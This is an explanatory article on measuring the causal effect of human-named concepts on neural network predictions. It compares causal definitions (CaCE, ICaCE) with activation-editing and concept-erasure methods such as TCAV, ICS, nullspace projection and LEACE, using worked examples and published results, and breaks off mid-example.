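# Erasing a concept from a neural network and the causal effect of that concept

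## What it means for a concept to cause a prediction

Concept-based explanation is a branch of machine learning research that describes the behaviour of neural networks in terms of properties people can name, such as stripes, gender or the presence of a car. It aims to find out how much such a property matters to a network's output. Some researchers delete or reverse the property in the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output, and record how much the output changes. Others try to change the property in the input. Both procedures yield a change in output, but whether that change is the effect of the property on the prediction depends on what "effect" means. Causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with the consequences of actions, defines the term precisely enough to check both procedures.

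Most of the networks discussed here are classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, and give a score to each of several classes, for instance a number between 0 and 1 for "bicycle". A photograph enters the network as a long list of pixel values. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called that layer's activation for the input, from the list before it, and the last layer turns its list into the scores. After training, this computation normally involves no randomness, so the same photograph always produces the same activations and scores.

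A concept is higher-level than a pixel. It can be an object, such as a car, or something more diffuse, such as night time or brightness above some threshold. No single number in the network has to correspond to it. A concept is primarily a fact about the scene or text, so to describe its effect on a score, we need an account of how the scene or text becomes an input and how the input becomes a score.

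### Cars and bicycles

The standard account comes from *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019). Its opening example is a classifier that detects bicycles. Cars and bicycles tend to appear together in the training images, with a correlation of 0.8, but the images are varied enough that the classifier has learned to detect bicycles without using the cars. If someone edits the cars out of the images that contain bicycles, the bicycle score hardly changes.

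An invented example shows how misleading the correlation can be. Suppose that half of the images contain a car, half contain a bicycle, and the correlation between the two is 0.8. Then 90% of the images with a car also contain a bicycle, compared with 10% of the images without a car. Suppose also that the classifier gives a score of 0.95 to every image with a bicycle and 0.05 to every image without one. The images with cars get an average score of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, and the images without cars get 0.14. The difference is 0.72, even though adding or removing a car would not change the score of any image.

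This is confounding, in which a shared cause makes a concept occur together with something else that affects the output. Here the shared cause may simply be that many of the photographs show city streets. The figure of 0.72 correctly describes which images get high bicycle scores, and someone could use it to guess the scores from captions. But it is wrong as an explanation of what causes the classifier's scores, and an engineer who used it that way would look for a fault that does not exist.

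Confounding can also give the estimated effect the wrong sign. If adding a car lowered every score by 0.04, the images with cars would still score 0.68 higher on average than the images without.

### From concepts to image to output

To separate the two kinds of statement, Goyal and colleagues write down a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, each of which computes some variables from their causes. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, describes such an equation as a physical process: nature looks up the current values of the causes and assigns the effect its value. Whatever the equations do not explain enters as background variables, or noise. For a classifier of images the model has three lines:

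(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ) = h(noise₁)

I = g(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ, noise₂)

output = f(I)

The function h determines which concepts are present, and it is the reason cars and bicycles appear together. The function g produces the image I from the concepts and an independent noise term, which covers everything about the image that the concepts leave open. The function f is the classifier. Concepts are treated as causes of the image because that is how images come about, even though in practice people look at the image first and name the concepts afterwards. A person who intends to write a 7 moves the pen to produce a picture of a 7. Similarly, the objects in a street, the light and the camera together determine the pixels in a photograph.

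Anyone who has the classifier knows f completely and can run it on any image, including images that no camera took. For ordinary photographs, nobody has the equations for h and g, because those functions represent the entire real-world process that produces a scene and its photograph. A concept can affect the output only through the image, so all the uncertainty about its effect is about what the image would have been if the concept had been different.

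Pearl defines an intervention, written do(C₀ = a), as replacing the equation for C₀ with the constant a and leaving the other equations unchanged. *Causality, mediation and time* explains that, in a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, this removes the arrows pointing into the variable, and with them the influence of any confounder. In the model for images, h first gives all the concepts their values, then C₀ is set to a regardless of the value h gave it, and then g produces the image. Selecting images that already contain a car is a different operation, because h produced those cars and tends to produce bicycles along with them.

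The causal concept effect, or CaCE, is the average difference in output between the two interventions:

CaCE(C₀, f) = E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)]

E stands for the average over all the images the model can generate. Without the interventions the formula becomes the conditional contrast, which Goyal and colleagues call ConExp and use as a baseline:

ConExp(C₀, f) = E[f(I) | C₀ = 1] − E[f(I) | C₀ = 0]

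In the invented example ConExp is 0.72 and CaCE is 0.

Statisticians often get from one quantity to the other by adjustment. They compare like with like inside groups that share the same values of the confounding variables, and then average over the groups. Pearl gives the formula, in which s runs over the values of a set of variables that blocks every confounding path between X and Y:

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σₛ P(y | x, s) P(s)

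Adjustment works perfectly for the cars. Images with a bicycle score 0.95 whether or not they contain a car, and images without a bicycle score 0.05 either way, so the adjusted difference is zero. But the calculation succeeds only because the bicycle is known to be the one thing that matters. For natural images, nobody can list everything that accompanies a car and might also change the score, and Goyal and colleagues conclude that adjustment cannot be trusted there. Conditioning on the pixels does not solve the problem, since the pixels are themselves a consequence of the concept. The remaining option is to change the images. The experimenter can do this exactly when a program draws or assembles them. Otherwise, a generative model has to stand in for g, and Goyal and colleagues use a conditional variational autoencoder.

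### The effect on one particular input

CaCE is an average over a whole population of inputs. Often the question is narrower: why did this review, or this photograph, get this score? Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, a benchmark made of restaurant reviews, define the individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE, for that purpose. For an input x in which the concept has the value c, the effect of changing it to c′ is

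ICaCE(x, c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x)

Here u is the state of the world that produced x, such as one diner's evening at one restaurant. The first term is the score of the review that the same diner would have written about that evening if, for example, the food had been bad.

Pearl computes such a counterfactual in three steps. Abduction infers the background conditions from the observations. Action replaces the equation for the concept with the concept's new value. Prediction runs the altered equations under the inferred background conditions.

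*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) gives a numerical example in which three variables are observed at X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. One set of equations that fits these numbers is X = a, Y = X + b and Z = X + Y + c, where a, b and c are the background terms. The abduction step solves for these terms, giving 1, 1 and −1. The counterfactual question is what would have happened had Y been 3, so the action step replaces the equation for Y with Y = 3. In the prediction step, X stays at 1 because it does not depend on Y, and Z becomes 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. The result applies to this particular case, rather than to some other case with Y = 3, because the background terms keep the values they had in the actual world.

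Suppose a photograph shows a car parked in front of a wall, and we want to know how the classifier would have scored the scene without the car. Abduction should recover the light, the camera angle and the wall, but the car hides part of the wall, so we can't tell from the photograph whether a bicycle is leaning there. Several backgrounds are consistent with the photograph, and the best we can do is average over them, using weights from the structural model. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that answers to counterfactual questions depend strongly on the details of this model, including how noise enters it. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) concludes that true counterfactuals for real texts have to be approximated, because obtaining them would require the complete process that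 generated the text.

In one respect, measuring a causal effect is easier with a classifier than in medicine. A doctor cannot observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. With a classifier, anyone who has both inputs can run f on each and subtract the outputs, but the second input is missing.

### Where the definition comes under strain

The equations assume that it is possible to change one concept and leave all the others as they were. Goyal and colleagues point out that this can fail when concepts exclude one another. Take "daytime" and "night time" as two separate concepts. Setting night time to 1 in a daytime scene, with daytime also left at 1, describes a scene that cannot exist, and g has no image to return. The usual repair is to merge the two into one concept with several values and to define the effect for a pair of them:

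CaCE(C₀, f, a, b) = E[f(I) | do(C₀ = a)] − E[f(I) | do(C₀ = b)]

The definition does cover combinations that are merely unusual, such as a car in a bathroom, which is rare but can be drawn. The classifier's score for such a picture may still be of no interest.

The effect also depends on g, which is why Goyal and colleagues attach g as a subscript to the averages in their definition. For example, g could be the natural process behind street photographs, in which a car comes with a shadow and reflections and usually stands on the road, or it could be a procedure that pastes the same cut-out car into the same corner of every picture. If the cut-out sometimes covers a bicycle, the bicycle score falls in those pictures, and the effect of cars under pasting is negative even though the classifier makes no use of cars. Both figures are correct answers to different questions, so a reported effect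 is incomplete without its g.

This dependence becomes awkward when the concept is "male" and the classifier detects "doctor". According to Goyal and colleagues, the ideal intervention replaces the male doctors in an image with female doctors who wear the same clothes and stand in the same position. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* notes that Pearl's framework allows an intervention on any node in a graph, but it is hard to decide what belongs to this node. The white coat can plainly stay and a beard presumably has to go, but a necktie or short hair could be treated either way. An analyst who lists the necktie as a separate concept will keep it, while one who doesn't will leave it to whatever g usually generates for a woman. The two can get different effects from the same classifier without either making an error. The measured effect still has meaning, but it is relative to a list of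 concepts, and for social categories that list is open to dispute in a way that it is not for cars. Goyal and colleagues grant that the intervention is hard but hold that an approximation is still worth having.

Finally, the concept needs a definite other value. This is simple for a car, because a street without the car is still a street. It is also simple for symptoms in the medical dataset of *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of synthetic texts with known causal structure, where each symptom is absent, mild or strong. In one example, a psychiatric technician writes a forum post complaining of dizziness, fever, headache and slight weakness. In the counterfactual post, the weakness is absent, and the technician describes the other complaints without mentioning fatigue.

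Gender and occupation have no such zero. A nurse who does not work in intensive care works in some other department, and the effect of moving from intensive care to psychiatry may not resemble the effect of moving to the emergency room. The effect of occupation is therefore defined only for a specific pair of jobs. For this reason, Toker and colleagues used the only concept-erasure method in their comparison on the medical data alone, arguing that erasure is ill-defined on the other datasets.

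A text can also leave a concept out. In CEBaB, a restaurant's food, service, ambiance and noise can each be positive, negative or unknown, where unknown means that the review doesn't express a view. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to predict star ratings from one to five, and measured how its prediction changed when people rewrote the reviews. Changing the food from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average. Changing it from negative to unknown raised the rating by only 1.00, and changing it from positive to unknown lowered it by 0.82. Removing a concept is thus an intervention with its own effect, which depends on what the review said before. The intervention changes only the text, since a diner who doesn't mention the food presumably still ate it.

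### Direct and total effects

So far the other concepts have stayed where they were. In many situations, though, a concept has consequences among the other concepts. Toker and colleagues build such links into their medical data, where sensitivity to light contributes to headache. For a patient with migraine and no nasal congestion, their equation for the headache comes down to

headache = 0.7 + 0.3 × light sensitivity + noise

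rounded to the nearest whole number and kept between 0 (absent) and 2 (strong). Take a patient whose noise term is 0.3 and whose light sensitivity is strong, which counts as 2. The sum is 1.6, so the headache is strong. Now set the light sensitivity to absent. The sum drops to 1.0, and the headache becomes mild.

The counterfactual post can be written in two ways. In one, the patient has no light sensitivity and a mild headache. The resulting change in the classifier's output is part of the total effect, which includes the effects of other concepts that change as a result. In the other, the patient has no light sensitivity but the headache stays as strong as in the original, and the comparison gives the direct effect. A concept that passes on part of the effect, like the headache here, is a mediator. Confounders stay fixed in both cases. The disease is a confounder here because it causes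 both the light sensitivity and the headache, so the patient has migraine in both versions. When Gat and colleagues have a language model rewrite a text, they instruct it to keep the confounders fixed, and to keep the mediators fixed only if they want the direct effect.

CaCE, as Goyal and colleagues define it, is a direct effect. Their equations overwrite C₀ after h has set the value of every concept, so the other concepts can't change in response. The edits in CEBaB are of the same kind, because the people who rewrote the reviews had instructions to change one aspect and keep everything else constant. LIBERTy instead measures total effects. In one of its interviews with nurses, which are used to predict exposure to violence at work, the intervention changes the nurse from a man to a woman. Because gender influences department in that dataset, the equations also move the nurse from psychiatry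 to intensive care. Both changes affect the prediction, and the whole difference counts as the effect of gender.

"Direct effect" can refer to more than one quantity. *Mechanisms and mediation in survival analysis* distinguishes the controlled direct effect, in which an intervention sets the mediators to a constant, from the natural direct effect, in which they take the values they would have had without the treatment. Pearl (2001) worked out the natural version. The distinction matters when effects are not additive. For example, if a classifier responds to light sensitivity only in patients with a strong headache, the controlled direct effect of light sensitivity is zero unless the headache is held at a strong level. CaCE is closer to the natural version, because each image keeps its own values for the other concepts.

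Whether to measure the direct or the total effect depends on the purpose. Suppose a classifier uses only what a post says about headaches. Light sensitivity has no direct effect on its output, but the total effect is not zero, because patients without light sensitivity have milder headaches. The total effect is the right measure of how predictions would shift if the patients were different, but it partly reflects facts about migraine. For a question about the classifier itself, the direct effect is usually the better guide. Questions of discrimination often have the same form. Pearl gives the example of an employer accused of favouring one sex, where a court may want to set aside any influence sex has through qualifications.

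The choice also affects any test of an explanation method. A method that perfectly recovered the direct effect of gender on the violence prediction would keep the nurse in psychiatry when changing the nurse's gender, and LIBERTy would count the difference as an error.

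## Erasing and flipping a concept inside the network

We could measure a concept's effect on one prediction by comparing the input with a version that lacks the concept, such as the same street photographed without the car, but we usually don't have that version. Another family of methods edits the network's activations instead, so nobody has to work out what was behind the car. An analyst takes the activation that the real photograph produces at some layer, edits it so that it no longer indicates a car, and lets the remaining layers compute a score from the result.

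Here a is the activation at the chosen layer and h is the rest of the network, so the original output is h(a). (In the causal model of images, h stood for a different function.) If a′ is the edited activation, the change in output is h(a) − h(a′). This change depends on how the analyst chooses a′. In most methods, the analyst first looks for a direction in activation space that corresponds to the concept.

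### Concept directions and the TCAV score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe a simple way to find such a direction. Suppose the concept is "striped". The analyst collects photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs, runs them all through the network and records their activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b:

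concept score = a·v + b

The classifier labels the concept as present if the score is positive and absent if it is negative. Activations with a score of zero form a flat boundary between the two groups. The list of weights, v, is a vector perpendicular to this boundary that points towards the striped side, and is called the concept direction, or concept activation vector (CAV). The network need not have learned "striped" as one of its classes. Some of Kim and colleagues' concept sets had only 30 pictures.

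The next step is to ask whether the score for a class, such as "zebra", rises when the activation moves a very small distance along v. The answer is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(a)·v

where ∇h(a) lists how fast the class score changes with each number in the activation. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, reports the share of images in the class for which S is positive. If the zebra score rises along the striped direction for 90 out of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9.

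Any two sets of pictures yield some direction, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the direction many times, typically 500, against different batches of random photographs. They accept the concept only if the resulting TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5.

The TCAV score does not depend on the size of S. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues point out in *Best of both worlds* (2021) that a step along v might raise a prediction from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9, and that TCAV counts either as one positive case. S also measures only the effect of an infinitesimal step, which can be a poor predictor of the effect of a larger change.

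### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has a single input:

F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a method that uses only the gradient attributes none of the output to x, even though x is the only input that can change the output.

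Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a reference input x′, the baseline. It follows the straight line from x′ to x and averages the gradients along the way. The credit for the i-th number in the input is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

In the example, the baseline is 0. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1, the whole change in output. With many inputs, the credits always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

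The baseline represents the absence of whatever is being credited. Sundararajan and colleagues defend using a baseline by analogy with blame. When people blame an event on a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause. For images, they suggest a black image as the baseline. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still gives the black image as its example of an "uninformative" baseline.

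A black image is not a fully neutral baseline, because each credit contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero wherever the photograph is also black. A black car therefore gets no credit, however strongly the network responds to it, though the same pixels can get a lot of credit with a white baseline.

### Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity

Schrouff and colleagues combine the two methods. Their Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity, or ICS, moves from a baseline activation a′ to the actual activation a and credits the concept with the part of the change that lies along v. For a direction v of length one,

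ICS(a, a′) = [(a − a′)·v] × ∫₀¹ ∇h(a′ + t(a − a′))·v dt

Some of their baselines are the activations of an image that is supposed to carry no information, such as a black, white or noisy image. Another, the entropy-maximising baseline, is a nearby activation at which the network is as undecided as possible between its classes. The remaining baselines start from a itself and take the concept out of it:

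concept-forgetting: a′ = a − λv

concept-occluding: a′ = a − (a·v + b) v/‖v‖²

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v. The concept-forgetting baseline subtracts a fixed amount of the concept direction, set by λ, from every activation. The concept-occluding baseline adjusts the amount to the input so that a′ lands exactly on the classifier's boundary, where the concept score is zero. Moving twice as far gives the flip:

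λ = 2(a·v + b)/‖v‖²

To check that the flip reverses the concept score, put the edited activation back into the classifier:

a′·v + b = a·v − λ‖v‖² + b = (a·v + b) − 2(a·v + b) = −(a·v + b)

For instance, let v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and let b = −0.8. The activation a = (5, 1) has a concept score of 3 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 3. Occluding subtracts 3v, which gives (3.2, −1.4) with a score of 0. Flipping subtracts 6v, which gives (1.4, −3.8) with a score of −3. Of all the activations with a score of −3, this one is closest to a, because moving at right angles to v adds distance without changing the score.

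Occluding a concept differs from flipping it, just as deleting a diner's praise of the food differs from turning it into a complaint. If the activation starts on the side without the concept, its score is negative, so λ is also negative and the flip adds the concept.

With any of these concept-removing baselines, the integral disappears. Since a − a′ = λv and v has length one, the first factor of ICS is λv·v = λ. The line from a′ to a consists of the points a′ + tλv, and by the chain rule the output changes along it at the rate

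d/dt h(a′ + tλv) = λ ∇h(a′ + tλv)·v

The right-hand side is exactly what ICS integrates from t = 0 to t = 1. The integral of a rate of change is the total change, so

ICS(a, a′) = h(a) − h(a′)

Schrouff and colleagues reach the same result through completeness. They choose perpendicular axes, the first along v. Since a and a′ differ only along v, the other axes get no credit, and v gets credit for the whole difference in output. The argument holds only if v has length one, but their appendix drops that assumption at this point. For any other length, the formula as written gives ‖v‖² times the difference in output.

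With these baselines, ICS needs no gradients. It amounts to running the last part of the network twice, once on the real activation and once on the edited activation a′. Whether the result can be read as the concept's effect depends entirely on a′. Schrouff and colleagues warn that removing a concept this way is not equivalent to estimating its causal effect, and that there may be no input that produces the flipped activation.

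Other baselines behave differently, because a and a′ then differ in many respects besides the concept. For the last layer of a network with two classes and the entropy-maximising baseline, Schrouff and colleagues derive

ICS = cos²θ × (p − 0.5)

where p is the predicted probability and θ is the angle between v and the weights of the network's last layer. If p is 0.9 and the angle is 60 degrees, the concept gets 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. The square makes the result sensitive to errors in v: a direction that is badly estimated, and so lies at a wide angle to the weights, gets almost nothing.

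### Tests with bars and pasted objects

The first test uses BARS, a set of noisy synthetic images of bars that are red or green and horizontal or vertical. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to detect the orientation, and it reached 100% accuracy on test images. Because a program draws the images, the researchers could change a bar's colour without changing anything else. This changed the prediction by only 0.0011 on average, so the network hardly uses colour.

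A linear classifier could nevertheless read the colour perfectly from all three layers of this network. The network made almost no use of this information, so BARS is a good test of whether a method can distinguish information that a network uses from information that is only present in its activations.

TCAV mistakenly found a significant influence of colour in two of the three layers. The reason is easiest to see at the last layer of a two-class network, where the score before conversion to a probability is w·a plus a constant, with w the weights and a the activations. Its derivative along the concept direction v is w·v, which is the same for every image. Even a tiny w·v therefore gives a TCAV score of 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. When Schrouff and colleagues retrained the directions on resampled pictures, the TCAV scores of irrelevant concepts jumped between 0 and 1.

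With a black image as the baseline, ICS gave colour a score close to 0 and orientation a score of about +0.5 for vertical bars and −0.5 for horizontal ones. This is an advantage over TCAV, and it arises because ICS measures how far the output moves as well as in which direction.

The second test uses BAM, in which objects such as dogs and backpacks are pasted onto scenes such as bedrooms and bowling alleys. One network was trained to recognize the object and another to recognize the scene. A good method should give "dog" a high score in the object network and a low score in the scene network. The contrast score is the concept's score in the network trained to recognize it, minus the highest score it gets for any class in the other network.

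At the last layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the median contrast scores for ICS depended heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline | Three objects | Three scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-forgetting, λ = 100 | 0.73 to 0.75 | 0.83 to 0.92 |
| Black image | 0.15 to 0.18 | 0.19 to 0.21 |
| Entropy-maximising | 0.05 to 0.06 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

With all three baselines, the concept scored higher in the network that needed it, but the estimates of its importance differ by a factor of four or more. The scores also depend on the layer. With the concept-forgetting baseline, the contrast for "dog" was 0.75 at the last layer, 0.48 one stage earlier and 0.07 one stage before that. Schrouff and colleagues suggest that the directions are harder to estimate in the earlier layers because those layers are wider. In support of this, the contrast on BARS fell from 0.45 to 0.15 when they cut the training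 pictures from 30 to 0.1 for each number in the activation.

### What λ does to the result

Much of the difference between baselines comes from the size of the edit. Suppose, as an invented example, that the probability of a class is σ(w·a), where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose also that v is almost at right angles to w, with w·v = 0.05. An image with w·a = 2.5 has a probability of 0.92. Subtracting 2v lowers w·a to 2.4 and the probability by less than 0.01, so the concept looks irrelevant. Subtracting 100v lowers w·a to −2.5 and the probability to 0.08, so the same concept appears to account for nearly the whole prediction.

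Schrouff and colleagues note that a small λ gives every concept a low score, while a large enough λ makes every direction look relevant. They left the choice of λ to future work. On BAM, λ = 100 still separated relevant concepts from irrelevant ones, since the contrast scores would otherwise have been low. But a contrast of 0.9 doesn't mean that the concept changes the probability by 0.9 in a typical image. If v has length one, a step of 100 is a flip only for an activation 50 units from the boundary.

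The flip and the concept-occluding baseline avoid an arbitrary λ by using the concept classifier to set the step size. This makes the choice reproducible, but it also makes the result depend on a classifier that the analyst trained separately. The classifier's boundary may not mark where the concept ends in the network itself.

Uninformative images cause a similar problem. On BARS, the orientation network classified an all-white image as a vertical bar with complete confidence. For images of pure noise, it usually assigned high confidence to one orientation or the other.

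### What the tests leave open

In BARS, colour is independent of orientation, and BAM has balanced combinations of objects and scenes to prevent confounding. Comparing the images that have a concept with those that lack it therefore gives the right answer, apart from chance variation. The tests show that ICS can give a low score to a concept that the network encodes but does not use. They do not cover the disputed case, in which the direction for "car" has to be learned from pictures that also tend to contain bicycles.

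Schrouff and colleagues tried ICS on natural photographs, where such correlations are common but the true effects are unknown. For the class "basketball", TCAV gave scores of 0.85 and 0.91 to the directions for the players' perceived gender and race, while the ICS scores were indistinguishable from those of directions trained on shuffled labels. Given the BARS result, the TCAV scores were plausibly too high. But the ICS scores used a white image as the baseline, and a poorly estimated direction could also have hidden a true effect. The classifier for race was right only 75% of the time. Schrouff and colleagues say the result does not prove that the network is free of bias.

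In a user study, 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners guessed whether a network would label a picture as a zebra. Those who saw ICS scores for each picture were right 82% of the time, compared with 69% for those who saw no explanation. This is evidence that the scores are useful, but a score can help people predict an output without being a causal effect, as the contrast of 0.72 for cars showed.

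### Erasing a concept from a language model

Researchers who study language models developed similar edits for a different reason. They wanted to remove attributes such as gender from the activations so that later computations could not rely on them. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, start with the step that the concept-occluding baseline uses: they train a linear classifier for the concept and remove the component of every activation along the classifier's weights w. Without the constant b, the edited activation is

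a′ = a − (a·w) w/‖w‖²

One such step is rarely enough, because a new classifier trained on the edited activations can often still detect the concept along another direction. Ravfogel and colleagues remove that direction too, train a third classifier, and continue until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. They call this iterative nullspace projection. A classifier's nullspace is the set of activations that its weights map to zero.

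One test of the method used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. At first, a linear classifier could separate words with male associations from words with female associations with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%. A small neural network, which can combine the numbers in nonlinear ways, still recovered gender with 85% accuracy. "Erased" therefore means only that linear classifiers can no longer find the concept. The later layers of a network are not linear, so they may still be able to use it.

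In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this procedure to measure how important a property is to a model. They erased the property from the model's activations and recorded how much worse the model became at its task. They introduced the method because the usual alternative, probing, only trains a classifier to read the property, and a property can be readable without being used, as the colour of the bars showed.

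Elazar and colleagues mainly studied the language model BERT, which represents each word in a sentence by 768 numbers at each layer and can predict words from these numbers. In one experiment, they gave BERT the whole sentence and had it reproduce each word from that word's final activation, which it did with 94.12% accuracy. When they erased the coarse part of speech, which divides words into 12 categories such as noun, verb and determiner, accuracy fell to 61.92%.

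This required removing 264 directions, and such a large edit might do damage for reasons unrelated to grammar. Elazar and colleagues therefore ran two controls. In the first, they removed the same number of random directions, which lowered accuracy only to 89.65%. In the second, they gave the correct part of speech back to the model as extra numbers and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered to 97.26%, which suggests that the model could compensate for the damage once it had the missing label. The recovery is weaker evidence that the edit removed nothing else, because retraining also gave the model a chance to adapt.

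The damage varied by part of speech. In a version of the experiment where BERT had to guess hidden words from their context, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. After the edit, BERT sometimes replaced a function word with a content word, for example "and" with "rotate".

By contrast, erasing the information about where phrases begin did no harm in the first experiment, although a classifier could read that information with 85% accuracy. Elazar and colleagues concluded that this part of the model does not use the information. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about such conclusions, because a model may hold a second copy of the information or produce the same behaviour in another way.

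### LEACE

Iterative nullspace projection can remove hundreds of directions, and it does not keep the total edit small. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the repeated training with a single formula. It relies on a theorem about when activations are useless to a linear classifier for predicting a concept. This happens if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. "Useless" means that no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the activations, for cross-entropy and every other convex loss.

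Write E[X] for the average activation, Σ_XX for the matrix of covariances among the numbers in the activation, and Σ_XZ for their covariances with the concept labels. The edited activation is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

The matrix W, the inverse square root of Σ_XX, rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P projects onto the directions that are correlated with the concept after this rescaling. W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from x. Of all edits that multiply by a matrix, add a constant vector and make the averages equal, this one changes the activations least in mean squared distance.

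For a concept with two values the formula becomes simpler. Let δ be the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. If Σ_XX has an inverse, then

r(x) = x − δ × [δ·Σ_XX⁻¹(x − E[X])] / [δ·Σ_XX⁻¹δ]

The edit moves every activation along δ, by an amount that depends on how far the activation is from the overall average. The shifts of the two class averages differ by exactly δ, so the averages coincide after the edit.

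LEACE's guarantee applies only to linear classifiers, because groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways. Suppose activations with the concept take the values −2 and 2 equally often, while activations without it are always 0. Both groups have an average of 0, so LEACE changes nothing, yet a nonlinear network could distinguish them by their distance from 0. The stopping rule of nullspace projection is also limited to linear classifiers, but LEACE's guarantee follows from a proof and doesn't require repeated training.

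The size of the edit strongly affects the measured importance of a concept. *LEACE* compares its formula with an older method, spectral attribute removal, by erasing part of speech at every layer of several language models. Both methods can make a concept unreadable to linear classifiers, but the older one doesn't correct for correlations within the activations. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with the older method. Removing random directions left it at 0.69. An analyst using only the older method would have attributed much more of the model's performance to part of speech.

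### The part-of-speech result, repeated

*LEACE* also repeats the amnesic experiment on BERT, erasing the part of speech from one layer at a time. Nullspace projection did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE did little damage before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. Nullspace projection removed 360 independent dimensions from the activation and still did not fully erase the concept, while LEACE removed 17. The paper concludes that the effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11.

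This is less of a reversal than it seems, because Elazar and colleagues had already found the peak at layer 11 with nullspace projection, in the same setting where BERT sees every word. They plotted the damage from erasing the property minus the damage from removing random directions. That subtraction may explain the disagreement, since it discounts harm that any edit of the same size would cause.

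Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the procedure with both controls. They added mean projection, from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022). For each value of the concept, mean projection subtracts the average of all the other activations from the average activation for that value, then removes the resulting direction. It removes 12 directions for the 12 coarse parts of speech, whereas nullspace projection removed 240 in their run. Unlike mean projection, LEACE also corrects for correlations among the numbers in the activation.

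The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent after each edit for coarse part of speech, finer part of speech (45 categories), and dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role. The figure in brackets is the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

| Edit | Coarse part of speech | Fine part of speech | Dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.12 | 94.12 | 94.12 |
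| Nullspace projection, original experiment | 61.92 (89.65) | 12.31 (56.47) | 7.05 (12.31) |
| Nullspace projection, repeated in 2025 | 72.95 (90.21) | 14.60 (4.86) | 8.74 (4.67) |
| Mean projection | 86.87 (94.05) | 65.39 (93.85) | 79.49 (93.98) |
| LEACE | 90.18 (93.95) | 70.96 (94.01) | 86.82 (93.71) |

In the repeated run of nullspace projection, random edits did more damage than targeted ones for two of the three properties, so the large losses from erasing those two are not evidence that BERT uses them. With mean projection and LEACE, random edits of the same size did almost no damage, but erasing the property still lowered accuracy. Restoring the correct labels brought accuracy back to between 96% and 97% for both methods and all three properties, compared with only 87% after nullspace projection of the dependency labels.

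These results support the claim that BERT uses all three properties, although each figure comes from a single run. They are much weaker evidence of how much it uses them. Erasing the coarse part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 percentage points in the original experiment, 21 in the repetition, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE, even though the model, task and property were the same each time. After each edit in the 2025 experiments, a linear classifier identified the part of speech little or no better than always guessing the most common label.

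## Why the effect of erasing can differ from the effect of the concept

These four figures range from 4 to 32 percentage points. At most one of them can be the causal effect of part of speech on BERT's accuracy, because that effect depends on the model and on how texts are produced, not on how an analyst erases the concept.

To get from "erasing C moves the output by d" to "C has a causal effect of d", an analyst has to assume three things:

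- The edit removes C from the activation and changes nothing else.
- The edited activation is the one the network would have computed if C had been different in the input.
- An activation with no trace of C corresponds to an input that lacks C.

Each assumption can fail, and an activation with only two numbers is enough to show how.

### Cars and bicycles again

Let K be +1 for a photograph with a bicycle and −1 for one without, and define C the same way for cars. As before, half of the photographs contain a car, half contain a bicycle, and K and C agree in 90% of them, so their correlation is 0.8. In this invented network, the activation is (K, C) and the bicycle score is 2K. The activation encodes whether the photograph contains a car, but the car has no effect on the score.

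Photographs with a car have an average activation of (0.8, 1) and photographs without one (−0.8, −1), so LEACE shifts activations along the difference, (1.6, 2). With the covariances of this example, the formula for a two-valued concept gives

r(K, C) = (K, C) − (1.6, 2) × 2C/4 = (K − 0.8C, 0)

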